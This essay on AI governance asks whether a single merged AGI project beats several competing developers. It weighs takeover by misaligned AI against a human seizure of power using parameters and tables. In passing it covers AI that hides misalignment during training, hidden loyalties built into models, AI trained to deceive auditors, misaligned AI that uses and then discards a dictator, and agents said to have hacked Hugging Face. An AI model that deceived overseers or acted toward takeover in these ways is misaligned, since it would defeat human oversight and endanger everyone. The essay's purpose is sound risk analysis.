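Owen Cotton-Barratt disputes that last assumption in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024). The essay compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could control the rest of the world and corrupted those who used it. It deliberately gives only one side, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might be inevitable or the best option available, because decentralised development could make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

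He thinks power corrupts mainly by protecting people from the opinions of others. Most of us want some good things and some selfish things, and we behave fairly well partly because other people reward us when we do and punish us when we don't. Someone who controlled the only powerful AI would no longer depend on anyone's approval. Advisers might stop passing on criticism, and each slightly unethical step might make the next easier to justify. The job would also attract people who wanted that sort of power. Even a well-meaning director might put off sharing control, since keeping it leaves every option open.

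If Cotton-Barratt is right, choosing a decent director offers less protection than it seems to, and p would rise after a merger. If p rose from 10 to 15 percent when two developers merged, and each had previously had a 70 percent chance of stopping the other, k would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate how much p would rise, and his evidence is ordinary experience of powerful people rather than a study of them.

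He expects that having several projects would reduce the problem considerably. They would compete to sell AI to everyone else, making everyone else more powerful, and they could punish any project that behaved badly. He still worries that three projects might collude. He also considers a compromise in which one project trains the models and licenses many companies to adapt and sell them. This would spread access, but somebody would still decide who got a licence, and that single point of control worries him most.

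Cotton-Barratt also thinks it is wrong to leave everyone else at one organisation's mercy, even if that organisation is benevolent. This objection affects how bad a seizure of power would be, which the next section discusses, but not how likely it is.

### Do separate companies already depend on the state?

A supporter of merging could reply that private developers are not really independent. If a president can already get what he wants from them, a merger adds little risk, and k is close to 1.

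Davidson partly agrees. He told AXRP that a few competing companies could be in quite a weak position if the executive demanded AI without guardrails. A company that refused might lose the contract to one that accepted. If each of five companies had an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing to supply robots loyal to the president, the chance that at least one would agree would be 67 percent. If the president needed only a small part of the army, one company might be enough, and competition would have helped him.

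In 2026 the US government got six of the companies to sign the White House accord, and later to accept deadlines for it, although no law required them to do either. This is some evidence that the companies are open to pressure.

This shows influence but is weak evidence about a coup. The accord's monitoring and outside audits should make it slightly harder to build a hidden loyalty into AI, and its terms don't require AI to be loyal to the president personally. A company's willingness to sign a voluntary safety agreement also doesn't help much in predicting whether it would refuse an order its own staff considered illegal.

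The June security memorandum on military AI is more relevant, because it requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use several vendors. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends something similar to protect against hidden loyalties, since no single vendor could then corrupt every system. Having several vendors also makes it easier for the government to drop one that refuses an order. The requirement therefore reduces the danger from company heads more clearly than the danger from a president.

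Pressure on separate companies is also slower and more visible than an instruction inside a government project. Five companies have five sets of lawyers and employees, any of whom might go to court or to the press. The events of 2026 justify raising h somewhat for today's companies, which lowers k, but they don't show that the companies have so little independence that a merger would make no difference.

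### A plausible range for k

Davidson's ranking is consistent with a k slightly below 1, but only for a careful project that replaces badly regulated companies. By late 2026 the American government was relying on voluntary promises, so it would be optimistic to assume it would strictly limit its own project. For a merger done with about the same care as current policy, a k of 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable. The low end suits people who expect one company to pull far ahead anyway or who think the president can already control them all, and the high end suits those who think rival developers could usually detect and stop each other's plots.

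The earlier estimate of f, the fraction of takeover risk that a merger would remove, was around 0.1 if China didn't react. At that value, and if AI takeover and a seizure of power would be equally bad, a k of 1.5 means that takeover must be at least five times as likely as a seizure to justify the merger. If k is 3, takeover must be at least twenty times as likely. If the two were equally likely, k could be no higher than 1.1, so the single project would have to be almost as hard to abuse as the companies it replaced.

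## Is rule by a small group as bad as takeover by misaligned AI?

The limit of 1.1 on k assumes that a seizure of power would be as bad as AI takeover. If it were only a tenth as bad, a merger could double the chance of a seizure of power and still break even. This relative badness, r, depends on what a dictator or a misaligned AI would do with lasting power, and on moral judgements that better forecasts wouldn't settle.

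One way to estimate r is to ask how much of a good future's value would survive each disaster. If a share y survives a seizure of power and a share x survives AI takeover, then

r = (1 − y) / (1 − x)

For example, if a dictatorship would preserve 60 percent of the value and AI takeover 20 percent, r is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

### Typical people and typical AIs

Tom Davidson argues for a high r in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note that Forethought released in January 2025 and revised in May. He first compares an average person with an average AI system and thinks the AI is much better, because the systems of early 2025 seemed to him more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

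He attributes this to training. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they were advantageous, and people still often gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers reward AI for being helpful and kind, and can monitor its behaviour and even its reasoning much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

Experiments with simple games give this some support. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time and human players about 37 percent. In a game where AI agents could donate to one another over several generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, but groups of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating altogether. These are old models, and they had no money or status of their own to lose by being generous.

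Davidson's own doubts are mostly about later systems. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train AI largely on automated tasks such as programming, where a computer scores the result. That training would reward steady progress and finishing on time much more than kindness. An AI with such drives might use the future for something people would find mostly worthless, though Davidson expects it would keep enough kindness to create a lot of value too. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem closer to this kind of AI than to the gentle assistants he had in mind.

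### What a takeover would reveal

An AI or a person that had seized power would probably be worse than the average AI or person, respectively. Davidson therefore compares AIs that seize power with people who do, and AI looks worse in this comparison than in the first.

Even if AIs would have better values than humans on average, the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the humans who would, because we know much less about what future AIs will value. Suppose we score values out of 10. Of 100 people, 90 score 6 and 10 score 3, for an average of 5.7. Of 100 possible AIs, 80 score 9 and the other 20, which care only about something strange, score 0, for an average of 7.2. If only those scoring below 4 would seize power, the human usurpers average 3 and the AI usurpers average 0.

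Davidson thinks this exaggerates the problem, because an AI with excellent goals might also seize power to achieve them. Respect for the law and a willingness to let humans correct it would stop such an AI. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to instil those traits, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give the AI good goals. If those traits were unrelated to good goals, the AIs that seized power in the example would average 7.2, the same as AIs in general. Davidson also doubts that AI would care about anything truly alien, since it seems to learn many of the concepts that humans use.

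Davidson expects many people who seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). They may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which an AI with strange goals probably wouldn't. But many rulers are cruel because they need to frighten rivals, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone.

Davidson adds that a human ruler might make enormous mistakes, for instance in handling threats or very dangerous technologies. He considers this a big advantage for AI, but it seems weaker than he suggests, because a person who used superhuman AI to seize power could also ask it for advice. Overall, he thinks AI takeover would probably be less bad than human takeover. He gives no number, but this implies an r somewhat above 1.

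### Hard and easy alignment

Readers' strongest objection to the note was that a very capable AI might hide its misalignment, as Kokotajlo warned, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that it is aligned. If so, a takeover wouldn't reveal much about its goals either, since there was never good evidence that they were benign. The reply was that developers could start with human-level systems and use AI they already trust to check each new generation. That might work, but it assumes that the first systems they trust are trustworthy.

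Another reader pointed out that AI often learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. Researchers could describe that mistake in ordinary language. The reader expected the mistakes of more complex systems to be harder to describe, but admitted having no strong evidence for this.

A third reader accepted Davidson's conclusion only if alignment turns out to be easy. Hard alignment would make AI takeover more likely and would make the AI's values worse if it took over. People who put a higher probability on AI takeover should therefore usually choose a lower r.

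However, a merger would mostly stop AI takeovers that a few more months of work would have prevented. In these cases, the developers would probably have come close to giving the AI good values, so the takeovers may be less bad than average. This is a reason to use a somewhat higher r in the break-even formula than for AI takeovers in general.

### Would a human ruler preserve more?

Critics of the note also argued that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people. Even a ruler who wants everyone to cower needs people to stay alive, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for humans.

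The reply was that we can't infer much from past conquerors such as Hitler, because they all needed other people. A ruler with superhuman AI could replace anyone he disliked with machines, and might find AI companions funnier and more loyal than human ones. If he killed 95 percent of the population, that would not seem a much milder disaster than AI takeover, even though the survivors might one day build a better world.

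The chance of recovery is probably the best reason to put r below 1. Human rulers age, change their minds and have children who may disagree with them. A superintelligent AI might do none of these things. But a ruler could ask AI to keep him alive, protect him from assassins and prevent any successor from undoing his work. Human rule therefore has a large advantage over AI takeover if the dictatorship begins with only moderately capable AI, but a small one if the ruler has time to use superintelligence to entrench himself.

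### Guesses about the value retained

One participant in an online debate put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25 percent and guessed that after one, the future would have 10 to 30 percent of the value it would have under human control. If intelligent aliens took over instead, the participant guessed around 50 to 90 percent, because aliens would at least have evolved in a position somewhat like ours. The opponent found it odd to rank aliens above AI, since developers train AI on human writing and try to give it human values.

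The opponent's own figure for misaligned AI was still 15 percent, which is within the first participant's range. The two mainly disagreed about delay. The opponent valued aligned AI at 100 percent if it arrived immediately but only 50 percent if it arrived in a century, mainly because the people and communities that exist now would be gone. If that loss is spread evenly, it is half a percentage point for each year of delay. The six extra months of pause in the earlier example would therefore reduce the value by about a quarter of a point, which belongs in m and is small compared with the estimated gain of 2.5 to 3.75 points.

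Neither participant gave a figure for a dictatorship. Their benchmark was human control in general, which includes some risk of dictatorship, so their figures don't exactly fit the definition of r. The table shows what the figures would imply if we ignore this difference. The dictatorship values in the first column are invented.

| Value kept after a seizure of power | r if AI takeover keeps 0% | r if AI takeover keeps 10% | r if AI takeover keeps 30% |
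|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 1 | 1.11 | 1.43 |

An r as high as 1.5 requires an unusual view, either that AI takeover would preserve at least a third of the future's value or that a dictatorship could be worse than an empty universe.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives indirect evidence that some researchers consider concentrated power very bad. It estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if transformative AI arrives on a medium timescale than if it arrives soon, mainly because early arrival makes extreme power concentration more likely. We can't get r from this comparison alone, because a large increase in the chance of a moderately bad dictatorship would have the same effect as a small increase in the chance of a terrible one.

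### Could a coup be better than the default?

If r is low enough, a coup could even be an improvement. When *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, a summary on an online forum claimed that preventing coups would be valuable even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. One reader replied that if human takeover were that much less bad, preventing coups could do harm.

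If a future with no takeover by humans or AI is worth 1, human takeover 0.9 and AI takeover 0, then a future with no risk of a coup and a chance a of AI takeover has an expected value of 1 − a. A coup that would end the race and prevent AI takeover is worth 0.9, so it is better than no coup whenever a is above 10 percent. If a is 30 percent, the future without a coup has an expected value of only 0.7.

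This assumes that coups replace good futures and AI takeovers in proportion to how likely each is. Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepted that a successful coup would leave a lower risk of AI takeover, but thought it would mostly replace futures that would have gone well. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't get many humans to supervise it, since most would oppose the plot. If the AI then hands over power, alignment was probably working, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

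Suppose only 5 percent of the futures that coups replace would have ended in AI takeover. Those futures have an average value of 0.95, so replacing them with coups worth 0.9 makes things worse, even if the overall chance of AI takeover is 30 percent.

Coup attempts could also cause AI takeovers. The plotter might train AI to deceive auditors, or might carry out plans he doesn't fully understand. Suppose that out of ten attempts, six succeed, two let misaligned AI take control, and two fail and change nothing. If a is 30 percent, the average value of an attempt is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68, slightly below the default of 0.7 even before we apply Finnveden's argument.

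Another participant doubted that a successful coup would be such good evidence of alignment. A misaligned AI might find a human dictator useful for a while and discard him later. A country that failed to prevent a coup would probably also have neglected basic precautions that help against AI takeover, such as secure computers and alignment audits. The international race might also continue. Finnveden answered that AI capable of a coup might soon be strong enough to end that race too, but only if its country had a big lead. He agreed that the case of the discarded dictator was partly a matter of definition. When the AI is certain to end up in charge, his argument works only if we count the coup as an AI takeover from the start.

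We can add pre-emption to the break-even condition. Let t be the fraction of the extra seizures of power that take the place of an AI takeover, and let f count only the AI takeovers that the merger prevents in other ways. With m at zero, one project is better when

f × a > (k − 1) × h × (r − t)

This barely changes the result if r is 1 and t is 0.05. But if r is 0.1 and t is 0.3, the right-hand side is negative for any k above 1, so the merger's extra coups count as a benefit. Someone with a very low r therefore also needs to estimate t, and Finnveden's argument is a good reason to keep t small.

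Finnveden also accepted that anyone who considers human takeover a tenth as bad as AI takeover should check whether measures against coups make AI takeover more likely. Opposing a single project might, but most other measures probably wouldn't. Alignment audits and protection against tampering with a model, for example, help against both.

### What counts as a loss

People who agree on every forecast can still choose very different values of r. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, r depends partly on how many of them would die. Suppose AI takeover has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make everyone's life half as good, for an average loss of 75 percent, while a dictator would kill 5 percent of people and make the other lives 20 percent worse, for a loss of 24 percent. Then r is 0.32. If AI takeover had only a 10 percent chance of killing everyone,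 its average loss would be 55 percent and r would be 0.44. A ruler of the whole world might also care much less about foreigners than about people in his own country, which would raise r for most of humanity.

For someone who cares mainly about the very long run, deaths in the first few years matter less than how the resources of space are used over billions of years. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that the future would be much less good after an AI takeover, but doesn't treat the number of deaths as very important for deciding what to do. On this long-run view, r depends on whether the ruler or the AI would use those resources better. A selfish ruler might leave most of them unused or use them for monuments to himself, so the survival of a few billion people wouldn't by itself make r small.

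Pluralists object to any future in which one person or one AI decides everything. If nobody can argue with the ruler, moral progress may stop. People with different values also lose the chance to strike bargains that give each of them most of what matters to them. Cotton-Barratt's complaint about leaving everyone at one organisation's mercy applies even if the organisation is kind. If losing a say accounts for half of the badness of AI takeover, r is at least 0.5, however well the dictator governs. Sceptics answer that AI persuasion could ruin public debate in a free society too, and that a wise ruler could find new ways to test his own moral views. Both are possible, but the second depends on wisdom that people who seize power rarely show.

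Concern about suffering can make r much higher, because even a small chance of a sadistic ruler matters if he could create suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose a seizure of power is usually half as bad as AI takeover, but has a 2 percent chance of being 25 times as bad. The average r is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 25 = 0.99, nearly double the usual value. Misaligned AI could also cause extreme suffering, particularly if it had learned a distorted version of human values, so this concern doesn't only raise r.

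The interests of AI itself could also count. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Barnett says that favoring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary. He would be fairly happy to give misaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share all his values. Anyone who agrees should count AI takeover as a smaller loss, which raises r. But sharing control under the law is very different from having AI seize all of it. An AI that training had selected for deceiving its overseers might also be more like a company that pursues profit forever than like a child.

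### Ruling one country or ruling the world

Most of these arguments are about permanent rule over the whole world. A coup in the United States might instead lead to ten terrible years followed by a return to democracy, or to a lasting dictatorship that other powerful countries could contain. Controlling the country with the best AI would be a good start toward world domination but wouldn't guarantee it.

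Suppose that permanent world rule is 0.8 times as bad as AI takeover, and that a coup that goes no further is 0.01 times as bad. The second figure is plausible for someone who cares mainly about the very long run. If half of all coups led to world rule, r would be about 0.41. If only a tenth did, it would be about 0.09. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, ten years of dictatorship in a large country would be a much bigger part of the total harm, so it would matter less whether a coup led to world rule.

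The value of r therefore has to match the event that h measures. Davidson's 10 percent guess covers American coups, some of which might not last or spread. Combining that guess with an r for permanent world rule exaggerates the danger unless nearly all of those coups would lead to such rule. Since h excludes dictatorships that soon collapse, it would be cleaner to lower h to leave them out and use a separate, lower r for lasting rule over one country.

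### How r changes the threshold

The break-even ratio is proportional to r. The table shows the ratio of a to h above which one project is better, first for the original invented example and then for the rough estimate that a merger would remove a tenth of the takeover risk. The last column shows the highest k at which a merger would break even if the two disasters were equally likely. All the figures leave out pre-emption and other downsides.

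| r | Break-even a/h (f = 0.3, k = 1.5) | Break-even a/h (f = 0.1, k = 1.5) | Break-even a/h (f = 0.1, k = 3) | Highest k if a = h and f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 5 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 1.07 |

Raising r from 0.1 to 1.5 multiplies the threshold by 15, while raising k from 1.5 to 3 multiplies it by 4. An r of 0.1 seems too low for lasting world rule, unless the ruler is likely to be benevolent or replaceable. An r of 1.5 requires a lot of optimism about misaligned AI or a strong fear that human rulers would be cruel. A range of about 0.3 to 1 is easier to defend, though it is only a judgement.

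The link between r and the difficulty of alignment can also change which side of the threshold somebody is on. Suppose two people both put h at 10 percent, k at 1.5 and f at 0.1, but the first thinks alignment is fairly easy and puts a at 5 percent, while the second thinks it is hard and puts a at 25 percent. Their ratios of a to h are 0.5 and 2.5. If both set r at 0.6, the threshold is 3 and both should oppose a merger. But if the second person expects a misaligned AI to preserve almost nothing of value, and so lowers r to 0.3, their threshold falls to 1.5 and they should support the merger.

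## How do membership and design move the threshold?

The rough estimates of 0.1 for f and 1.5 to 3 for k are for an American merger carried out with about as much care as current policy. Different members and rules would change both numbers. A coalition might have more time to pause and more people in a position to stop a would-be dictator, but it might lose its lead while its members argued.

### National, coalition and UN-led projects

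In the earlier example, the project needed a two-year pause, and an American merger lengthened the possible pause from two months to eight, so w was 0.25. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could restrict China's access to chips and the machines that make them. If that lengthened the lead from eight months to 14, w would be 0.5. A UN-led project that included China would have no rival to stay ahead of, so it could take the full two years, and w would be about 0.92. The table combines these values of w with a value of s between a third and a half.

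| | f | k | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| American project | 0.08 to 0.125 | 1.5 to 3 | Depends mostly on how rivals react |
| Coalition of democracies | 0.17 to 0.25 if its lead is 14 months | Lower if the other members can see and stop an abuse | Higher if more members mean more leaks, lower if outsiders share the benefits |
| UN-led project including China | 0.3 to 0.46 if everyone obeys | Unclear, with more governments watching but no rival developer anywhere | Higher if negotiations take years |

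The f column is close to a best case. Forethought's comparison warns that a coalition would be more bureaucratic than a purely American project, and might fall behind its competitors or become incompetent enough to let AI take over. A UN-led project would need more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) adds that keeping secrets would be very hard with staff from nearly 200 countries.

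### If the project became a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason to care about membership: the first AGI project might end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control systems that could do nearly all economic work, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board alone would decide whether to hand power back.

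This depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little from outside suppliers. Forethought considers that plausible but far from certain.

A company is the least likely developer to end up in this position, because its government has an army and can take the company over. Forethought nevertheless thinks the scenario favours a government-led project. A company that did get there would answer to its chief executive or its largest shareholders, and nobody has tested corporate rules on political power. In the formula, private ownership might therefore lower h but raise r. Forethought also expects a government would step in once a company got close, probably in a hurry and without its allies.

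The argument for having several governments rather than one is that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting dictatorship, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.1 percent. But leaders' ambitions aren't independent if the same political movements spread between countries. The median leader also matters only if votes are spread fairly evenly, and Forethought's own plan gives the United States a majority.

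Forethought gives three reasons for not including every country from the start. The United States would probably refuse, and might then build AGI alone. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while extending this to eight billion adds only one or two more. And in a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries likely to join.

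The second reason is weak because it depends on measuring representation in powers of ten, a scale that the billions of people left out have little reason to accept. The survey is more relevant to k, though it measures what people tell pollsters rather than what their governments would do with superintelligence.

### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, worked out a coalition of this kind in enough detail to draft a treaty, although he has since become more hesitant about it. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could buy shares, and companies could too if they were worth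 more than $1 trillion.

Under the draft treaty, members would agree to limit AI training outside the project to 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Anyone who wanted to exceed that would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model wasn't becoming able to automate AI research. Countries that obeyed the limit without joining would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

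The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks the ability to stop and start at the crucial time matters more than delaying it. If the project hired several companies, though, they might race for the next contract.

He thinks the United States might agree to all this in return for money, foreign researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. These threats would be more believable if governments thought AGI was close.

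Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking everything once AGI exists. The first is shared custody of the model weights. The project would encrypt them, and at least two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which can split a key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it and any five reveal nothing.

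The second safeguard would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill suspects that the US government wouldn't accept this, so he also gives a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This version protects the allies much less, because if they destroyed all their chips, the United States could still run the AGI on the remaining ones.

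Bostrom describes another arrangement that would prevent any one country from holding the project hostage. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down only if at least six countries stopped sending.

A more basic weakness of shared custody is that a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so an American government that seized a data centre while the model was running might get a usable copy. MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

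### Who could outvote whom

Members of the project would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

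The United States could block any major decision, because all the other members together would have only 48 percent of the vote. It could not pass one alone, and even with all eight other founders it would have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds required. Any four founders could also block a major decision, however few shares they held, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this protection for the smaller founders, but his draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference matters because the actual American share of the votes could be well above 52 percent. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably wouldn't either.

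| Shares without votes | American share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 14.7 |
| Companies own 10 points | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies own all 23 points on sale, or nobody has bought them | 67.5% | 0 |
| The same 23 points, plus the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% | 0 |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could have two thirds of the votes on the first day. The drafters could prevent this by fixing the American percentage of the votes instead of the shares, or by restoring the founders' rule.

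Even then, the two-thirds rule would mostly stop the project from doing something bad, and would be less useful when somebody had to act. Enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so the United States could veto any enforcement against it. Decisions not on the list are ordinary, which presumably includes hiring senior staff and deciding how much computing power goes to safety research.

A vote on the AI's values also would not reveal a hidden loyalty. Under the draft, the AI should not be loyal to any single person or country, but someone has to verify that it isn't. The coalition would have a much lower k than an American project only if the other founders had their own engineers inside it, with enough access to test the models.

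### Would the rules outlast success?

In Forethought's note on a western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. They had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

Bostrom cites the atomic bomb project as an uncomfortable precedent. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue after the war unless both sides decided to stop. In 1946, after the bomb had been built, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to repeat much of the work at great expense. A formal treaty would be somewhat stronger than those agreements, but American courts give a later act of Congress priority over a treaty, so other members would have no legal remedy in the United States if Congress broke it.

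Britain had no way to switch off the American bomb programme, whereas MacAskill's founders would have kill switches, pieces of the key and control over chipmaking equipment. But these work best before the project succeeds. Withholding equipment is a weak threat against an AI that can design a replacement, and a kill switch is useless if a copy of the model is running somewhere else. The allies would have to act early, when the evidence of abuse would probably still be ambiguous, and they would be shutting down a project they had invested enormous sums in.

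MacAskill's treaty is temporary, and members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat also began with temporary arrangements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations for its definitive agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. Four years was acceptable for communications satellites, but if superintelligence arrived within months of AGI, the United States could reach the final negotiations with far more power than any other party.

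A small chance that good rules collapse can undo most of their benefit. Suppose k is 1.2 if the rules hold and 4 if they collapse, and the chance of collapse is 20 percent. The average k is then 1.76. With f at 0.2 and r at 1, the break-even ratio rises from 1 to 3.8.

### One developer for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a much stricter monopoly. MAGIC would be the only organisation on Earth allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. They would lower the limit as better algorithms achieved more with less computing power. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

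MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing AI. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable, and if not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk, also recommends MAGIC and argues that a global cap on computing power would let it do this research without being drawn into a race.

If the ban held, f could be higher than for any other design. It could exceed s, since MAGIC would also abandon training methods that might fail even without a race. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, however, that there is little empirical evidence for the safer kinds of AI they want MAGIC to build, and that putting all the research in one place could slow the search for them. They don't discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

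MAGIC's effect on k is much harder to judge. An American project would still leave Chinese developers who could detect an abuse or resist a dictator, whereas MAGIC would leave no outside developers to do so. Many countries would take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research, and staff would vet results before sharing them even with researchers from member states. The proposal has no voting rules, but it mentions a possible network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If those laboratories could also test each other's models, they would restore some of the protection that Davidson sees in having two developers.

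### A company that anyone can buy into

Bostrom's open global investment model keeps AGI in private companies but lets people and governments worldwide buy shares. He describes one version with several companies and another with a single "AGI Corp", and doesn't choose between them. Only the AGI Corp version is a single project. The US government could help AGI Corp buy its rivals, or refuse to license any other company, while promising never to nationalize it.

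Widely owned shares don't guarantee widely shared control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, while a special class reserved for founders and other key parties has 1,000. If that class made up 1 percent of the shares and the rest were ordinary, its owners would have 91 percent of the votes. The value of k therefore depends heavily on who gets the special shares.

Bostrom and Forethought disagree about whether company law could restrain such an organisation. Bostrom trusts it more than new institutions because courts have a long record of protecting property. The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. He also likes that the company and the government could each block the other. Forethought worries that a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the board.

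The speed of AI progress may determine this. Shareholders could take a company to court and win over ten years, but probably not over ten months. Bostrom himself says that in a fast transition the result would depend on a few people in key posts, and that effective oversight might need an unusually close relationship between company and government. That would weaken the independence that was supposed to make each a check on the other.

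His argument about fairness is stronger. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The more equal spread of share ownership is a reason to expect less resentment abroad, and perhaps less sabotage, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a coup.

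### Limiting what the project may do

Another option is to keep one project but give it a smaller job. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

In a fuller version of the idea, more than five companies would turn the models into products and compete on price. The project would be banned from lobbying, selling services or doing anything else outside its job. Western companies would no longer race to train bigger base models, and no single organisation could charge monopoly prices or keep AI from everyone else.

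The project would still need AI agents that do AI research, partly to test whether they are safe, and these are among the most useful tools for anyone planning to seize power. The project could also put a hidden loyalty into the base model, and all the companies' products might inherit it. Unlike with a closed project, the companies could look for one, but only if they got the full weights and were good enough at testing them. The companies could also race one another in the later stages of training, so this design might have a lower f as well as a lower k.

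Other safeguards govern how the project makes decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralize, but sets out what a US government project would need. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more access. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At each checkpoint, developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and a team separate from the one managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

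For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a system for sending intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff could also raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and someone would have to resolve each objection rather than just file it.

Most of these measures would raise f, because they make a project that has time to pause more likely to do so. They would affect k less. The board and the auditors could obstruct a director who wanted to seize power, but a president with the same aim might replace them or keep them uninformed. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president.

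### Good and bad versions

Hadshar and Davidson think how projects are set up and governed matters more than how many there are. A single project could be an accountable body with strict limits, or a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a few people with friends in government. Several companies could face rules that prevent disasters, or rules that waste safety researchers' time. It's much easier to say which version of each we would prefer than whether one project is generally better than several.

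The table compares a favourable and an unfavourable project with two versions of several companies. All the numbers are invented, and r is 0.6.

| | AI takeover | Seizure of power | Other costs (m) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-designed project | 12% | 11% | 0 | 18.6 |
| Badly designed project | 22% | 30% | 1 | 41 |
| Well-regulated companies | 15% | 7% | 0 | 19.2 |
| Lightly regulated companies | 20% | 10% | 0 | 26 |

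Compared with the lightly regulated companies, the good project has an f of 0.4, a k of 1.1 and a break-even ratio of 0.15. AI takeover is twice as likely as a seizure of power, so merging is clearly right. The bad project has an f of −0.1 and a k of 3, so no ratio could justify it.

The two projects differ by 22.4 points, while the good project and the well-regulated companies differ by only 0.6. So far Hadshar and Davidson are right, but the bad project is 15 points worse than the lightly regulated companies. In this example, the number of projects makes a large difference only if the government is incompetent. The earlier point about bad appointments suggests this would hold outside the example too.

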